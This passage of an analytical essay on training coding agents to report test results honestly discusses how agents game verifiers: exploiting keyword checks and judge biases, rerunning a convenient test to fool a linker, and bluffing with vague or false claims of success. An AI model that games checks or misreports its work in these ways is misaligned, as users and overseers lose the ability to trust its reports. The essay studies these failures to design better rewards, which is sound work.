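| accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | the model improved but stopped well short of a clean run |
| accepts any answer that contains "python" | performance fell to almost nothing |

Gupta and Joshi measured the effects in the last two rows. A clean run reached 85.6%, the "Certainly" run 64.3% and the "python" run 0.6%. The "python" run failed because the model had learned to write code with an invented output instead of doing the sum, not because of the word itself. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on how often the model already shows the rewarded behaviour and whether that behaviour goes with right or wrong answers.

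The strict rule for vague mentions resembles the verifier that rejects English. The Qwen model trained with that verifier learned to answer in Chinese, so it seems reasonable to expect an agent trained under the strict rule to learn to write paths, as the designer wants. The generous rule resembles the verifier that accepts a keyword. Agents already write vague phrases often, so they would not have to discover the trick. Whether performance would stall or collapse probably depends on how often vague claims are false, and a rule that rewards vagueness mainly when claims are false would increase that share.

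Some designers soften a strict checker by rechecking the answers it rejects. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) keeps a fast rule-based checker and uses a small language model to review its rejections. For vague claims, the reviewing model would read the log and pick the test the claim most likely refers to. This would accept some true claims that the checker had rejected, but it would also restore some of the reward for vague false ones.

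An agent can also exploit a linker without changing the wording of its report. If the linker matches "that test" to the latest run, the agent can rerun the client test just before it writes the report. Models don't exploit every flaw, though. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, models exploited six of eight biases that researchers had planted in a judge, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. In another, the judge tended to accept answers that opened like a chain of reasoning, and 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

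You can't detect the problem from the training record. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that when a verifier accepts every right answer and some wrong ones, no program that sees only the answers, the scores and the model's internals can identify which accepted answers are wrong, or even detect that any are. The generous rule is such a verifier if its list of candidates is complete, because it then never rejects a true claim. The paper also found that true labels for some of the accepted answers could fix this. In simple simulations and in a language model, they lowered the share of accepted errors and raised the share of right answers.

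For linking, a label of this kind requires a person to read the session and decide which artifact the agent meant. Egashira and colleagues also tried using a perfect verifier on some of the training steps. Using it every tenth step was enough to let a stalled run progress slowly, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step, and the models usually kept the rewarded habit anyway. An agent trained on occasional human checks might therefore become more truthful but still write vague references.

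### When a vague claim becomes a bluff

An agent that doesn't know whether its fix worked can name the test and risk being contradicted, or it can write something too vague for the checker to resolve. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a similar choice. A model decides whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, and it earns *r* only if a program confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it earns *b* without any check, so bluffing on a buggy function always earns *b*.

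Let *p* be the model's chance of producing a valid counterexample when it tries. An honest attempt earns *pr* on average, so it beats the bluff when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold on code, on logic puzzles in which a model decides whether a statement follows from given rules, and on school mathematics, where the safe answer was "I don't know". They measured *p* before training, and no run above the threshold collapsed. They define collapse as giving the honest verdict on at most 20% of the relevant items.

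Runs just below the threshold could end in either bluffing or honest attempts. Bluffing displaces honest attempts, but practice also makes those attempts more successful, and Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race. In one set of four runs at a ratio of 0.95, every run fell towards bluffing and then recovered to between 68% and 85% honest. As a control, they replaced the check with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's original success rate. All four lottery runs collapsed into bluffing because better attempts earned no extra reward.

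Their threshold applies fairly directly to vague claims. Suppose an agent puts the chance that its test passes at *p*. Under the generous rule a vague claim earns 1 if it is true and 0.83 on average if it is false. If a named claim earns *r* when true and nothing when false, naming the test is better only when

$$pr > p + 0.83(1-p)$$

At *p* = 0.8, *r* has to exceed 1.21, and at *p* = 0.5 it has to exceed 1.83. With equal rewards, an agent that has any doubt about its claim earns more on average by being vague. Under the strict rule, a vague claim earns almost nothing, so the named claim earns more on average at any realistic *p*. Bottman and Oblomkov ran the logic puzzles with a reward that paid only for valid proofs, which is the closest match to the strict rule. The models stayed between 90% and 99.5% honest.

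The reward for named claims can be set too high. When the reward for an honest "buggy" was three times the break-even amount, the code models began to call correct functions buggy too. They recognised 80% and 74% of correct functions before training, but only 45% and 52% after 100 steps. In reports, too large a bonus for exact names might well lead the agent to name an artifact when it has no good reason to choose that one over another.

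Bottman and Oblomkov suggest giving a large reward at first, with the check in place, and reducing it once the model has improved. On the harder logic puzzles, a model that had first trained only for valid proofs stayed at least 67% honest after the reduction in all three runs. When the same model trained at the lower reward from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered to at most 47%. A designer could give a bonus for named artifacts early in training and reduce it once agents name them by habit.

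The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and trained for 200 steps or fewer, and many of the measured thresholds rest on one run at each end. The experiments also differ from report writing, because the models either produce a valid counterexample or don't, whereas an agent that writes a report has usually seen the test results and often knows whether its claim is true.

### Asking the agent what it meant

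The checker could ask, "Which test did you mean by 'that test'?" An honest answer identifies the test the reference points to. Asking also takes less time and effort than a dispute with a user. In the coding sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, users who challenged a false or unsupported claim needed an average of 4.3 more turns to sort it out, and the agent spent nearly 13 minutes responding and running tools.

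But an agent that has read the log knows which candidates support its claim. If it always picks one of those, a false claim passes whenever any candidate supports it, just as under the generous rule, which passes 83% of false vague claims. If nine agents in ten answered honestly, about 8% would pass. That share would probably grow during training, because convenient answers get more reward. Yang and colleagues' data can't show how often agents answer honestly, because they included only cases where the agent had conceded or corrected its error. There appears to be no published study in which a checker asks an agent which artifact it meant.

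Collecting the agent's answer before it sees a verdict helps somewhat, because an agent that learns the claim fails for the server test could switch to the client test. The checker also has to ask about every vague mention, or a random sample of them, because asking only about the doubtful claims would reveal which ones they are. Even so, the agent in the two-test session has read the output of e4 and can tell without a verdict that the client test is the convenient choice.

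The checker can discourage the convenient answer by writing it into the report. If the agent answers "the client test", the user reads "tests/client/test_retry.py passes now" and can see that nothing covers the server test. If the reward includes a term for covering the user's request, it would then drop, because the client test makes the agent's claim true but doesn't satisfy a request about the server test. This works only when the request identifies an artifact. If the user had written "fix the failing tests", either answer would fit the request.

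A stronger safeguard is to collect the answer before the result exists. The runtime could have the agent state, with each command, which part of the request the command is meant to check, and store that statement with the run's receipt. In the session, the agent would have had to declare before e4 whether it was rerunning the client test to check the user's request or for some other reason. It could still have declared the wrong purpose, but without knowing whether the test would pass.
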